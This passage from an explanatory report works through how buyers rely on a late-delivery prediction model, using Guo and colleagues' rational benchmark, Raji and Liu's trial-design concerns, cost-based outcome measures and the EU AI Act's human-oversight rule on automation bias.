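### Comparing buyers with the best use of the same information

These rates don't show how well the buyers could have done. Guo and colleagues compare people with a hypothetical decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information. They then divide people's shortfall into two parts.

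Suppose the 100 disagreements in the earlier example fall into two groups:

| | Orders | Model right | Buyers right at first | Orders on which buyers followed the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news from the supplier | 60 | 48 | 12 | 51 |
| News from the supplier | 40 | 12 | 28 | 14 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 40 | 65 |

The best policy is to follow the model when there is no news and keep the first answer when there is, which gives 48 + 28 = 76 right answers. Guo and colleagues call this the rational benchmark. Their baseline is the score from always following the model or never following it, whichever is higher, and here it is 60. Using the information well can therefore add up to 16 right answers. The buyers got 65 right, so they gained 5 of those 16.

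The other 11 have two causes. The buyers followed the model on 65 orders, when the best number was 60. Someone who had to follow it on exactly 65 but chose them as well as possible would pick all 60 orders without news and 5 with news. The expected number of right answers would be

48 + 5 × 0.3 + 35 × 0.7 = 74.

Buyers therefore lose 76 − 74 = 2 right answers by following the model too often (the reliance loss) and 74 − 65 = 9 by following it on the wrong orders (the discrimination loss). Telling buyers to trust the model less would address only the smaller loss. Marking orders that have an unread supplier message might reduce the larger one.

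Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalyzed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI system. People followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. The original researchers had instead suspected that explanations had not helped because people relied on the AI too much.

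In another reanalyzed experiment, people judged hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at the task. Even combining their judgments with the AI's perfectly would barely have beaten always following the AI, so no display could have made people much better than the AI alone. A company can use past orders to estimate how much combining judgments could improve on always following the AI before it pays for a simulation.

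In a third reanalysis, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and they performed better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no. It could therefore help to ask buyers both to estimate the chance of a harmful delay and to decide whether to pay the fee. If a buyer puts the chance above the cost-loss threshold and still doesn't pay, the problem is how they decided, not how they read the screen.

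The benchmark depends on how the analyst groups the orders. If every order forms its own group, the "best" policy uses hindsight to pick the correct answer and is right all 100 times. If the groups are too broad, the benchmark misses information that buyers could have used. Guo and colleagues calculate a high and a low version of the benchmark, and use held-out cases to check that the groups for the low version aren't too narrow. Their method lets the decision-maker choose only between the two answers, so it would have to allow blends of them for delays measured in days.

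When some mistakes cost more than others, the comparison should measure results in money. Wrongly following the model on an order matters little if either choice costs about the same, but a great deal if the mistake stops the production line.

### What to randomize

The simulation asks buyers for a first answer on every order, which is not how they normally work. Only a trial in normal use can show whether the new screen saves money, and its result depends on what the company randomizes:

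| Unit | How the trial works | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Each buyer sees the new screen for a random half of the orders | The two halves share one buyer's attention and experience |
| Week | All buyers switch screens in randomly chosen weeks | Buyers remember what they learned, and orders stay open for many weeks |
| Buyer | Each buyer uses one screen throughout | There are few buyers, and they differ |

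Randomizing by order gives the largest sample, but it assumes that the screen a buyer sees for one order doesn't affect decisions about the others. Raji and Liu (2025) question this assumption in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. They discuss a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw risk scores only for defendants with even case numbers. A judge who sees scores half the time may ignore them to stay consistent, and might use them more if every case had one.

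Their formula shows how this could distort a trial of the buyer's screen. Suppose buyers on their own would expedite 5% of orders, while the model recommends expediting 25%. When they disagree with the model, they follow it 30% of the time, plus 0.4 percentage points for each 1% of their orders that have the new screen:

| Share of orders with the new screen | How often buyers follow the model when they disagree | Increase in the share of orders expedited |
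|---|---|---|
| Half | 50% | 0.5 × 20 = 10 points |
| All | 70% | 0.7 × 20 = 14 points |

A trial that randomized by order would find the 10-point effect, although giving the screen to everyone would have a 14-point effect.

Limited capacity can distort the result the other way. If buyers respond less as they see more warnings, showing the screen for only half of the orders keeps the number of warnings low, and the trial overestimates the effect. Buyers may also respond less after seeing the model make mistakes. Raji and Liu simulated such behavior with the Dane County data. Changing how they assigned scores to judges altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for one group of defendants and hardly at all for another. Because they assumed the behavior, the simulations show how large the bias could be, not how large it usually is.

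The limit of ten calls a day can also make the trial show a benefit that doesn't exist. Suppose the new screen leads a buyer to move two calls from orders without it to orders with it, and each call saves 500 on average. Orders with the new screen then save 1,000 more and the others save 1,000 less, so the trial shows a difference of 2,000 although total savings have not changed.

Earlier field trials faced some of these problems. In the Colorado child protection trial, the same teams handled households with and without a score, so habits they learned from the scores could have improved results in both groups and hidden part of the benefit. The admissions trial largely avoided differences in exposure because it varied only which of two models supplied the score.

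For the purchase-order screen, randomizing by buyer seems best if the company has enough of them. A large number of orders doesn't make up for a small number of buyers. Suppose 24 buyers have 200 orders each, and 5% of the variation in cost is due to differences between buyers. The 4,800 orders then provide only as much information as

4,800 / (1 + 199 × 0.05) ≈ 438

independent orders. The company can reduce this problem by pairing buyers who had similar costs last year and choosing at random which one in each pair gets the new screen.

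If there are only a handful of buyers, each could instead use both screens for several months, in random order. The analyst would leave out orders that were open when the screen changed. Buyers who start with the new screen may keep some of its habits, so this design could understate the difference between the screens' effects. A very large company could randomize at two levels, as Raji and Liu suggest, with some buyers seeing the new screen for all their orders, some for half and some for none. This would show whether the effect depends on how often a buyer sees the new screen.

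### Counting cost instead of clicks

The main outcome should be the total cost per order, including expediting fees, losses from harmful delays and the buyers' time. Clicks, overrides and even the number of late orders can improve while costs rise. In this example, each fee is 400 and each harmful delay costs 5,000:

| Per 1,000 orders | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 60% | 80% |
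| Orders expedited | 50 | 120 |
| Expediting fees | 20,000 | 48,000 |
| Harmful delays | 30 | 27 |
| Losses from harmful delays | 150,000 | 135,000 |
| Total cost | 170,000 | 183,000 |

Buyers follow the new screen more often and have fewer harmful delays, but the company pays 28,000 more in fees to avoid 15,000 in losses. Clicks and overrides can still help explain such a result.

The company should record each order's slack and potential loss before the trial starts, so that nobody can adjust them later to favor one screen. It should count every order, including those the buyer never opened, because a new screen could improve how buyers handle the orders at the top of the list while they neglect the rest. A single stopped production line could determine the result, so the analyst should check whether it holds without the few largest losses. The plan could exclude the first month, because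 buyers need time to get used to a new screen.

### The EU rule on automation bias

The EU's AI Act will require measures against over-reliance on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the Act's rule on human oversight. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must enable the people overseeing them to stay alert to automation bias, which here means relying on the output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it.

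The rule does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products.

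Awareness alone may do little to prevent over-reliance. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty is hard to enforce, and that its focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that lead people to over-rely. The students in the NASA flight experiment knew that their automated aid could fail but still followed many of its wrong recommendations.

An ordinary purchasing tool would not normally be high-risk, because predicting late deliveries is not among the listed uses. The Act can also class a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. But under the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), systems meant only to optimize performance or make a service more efficient do not have a safety function. The classification could change if the company used AI to rate its buyers from their override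 records, since that would be a form of employee evaluation.

Companies that provide or use AI systems of any risk level have a milder duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Having buyers practice on past orders could be one such measure.
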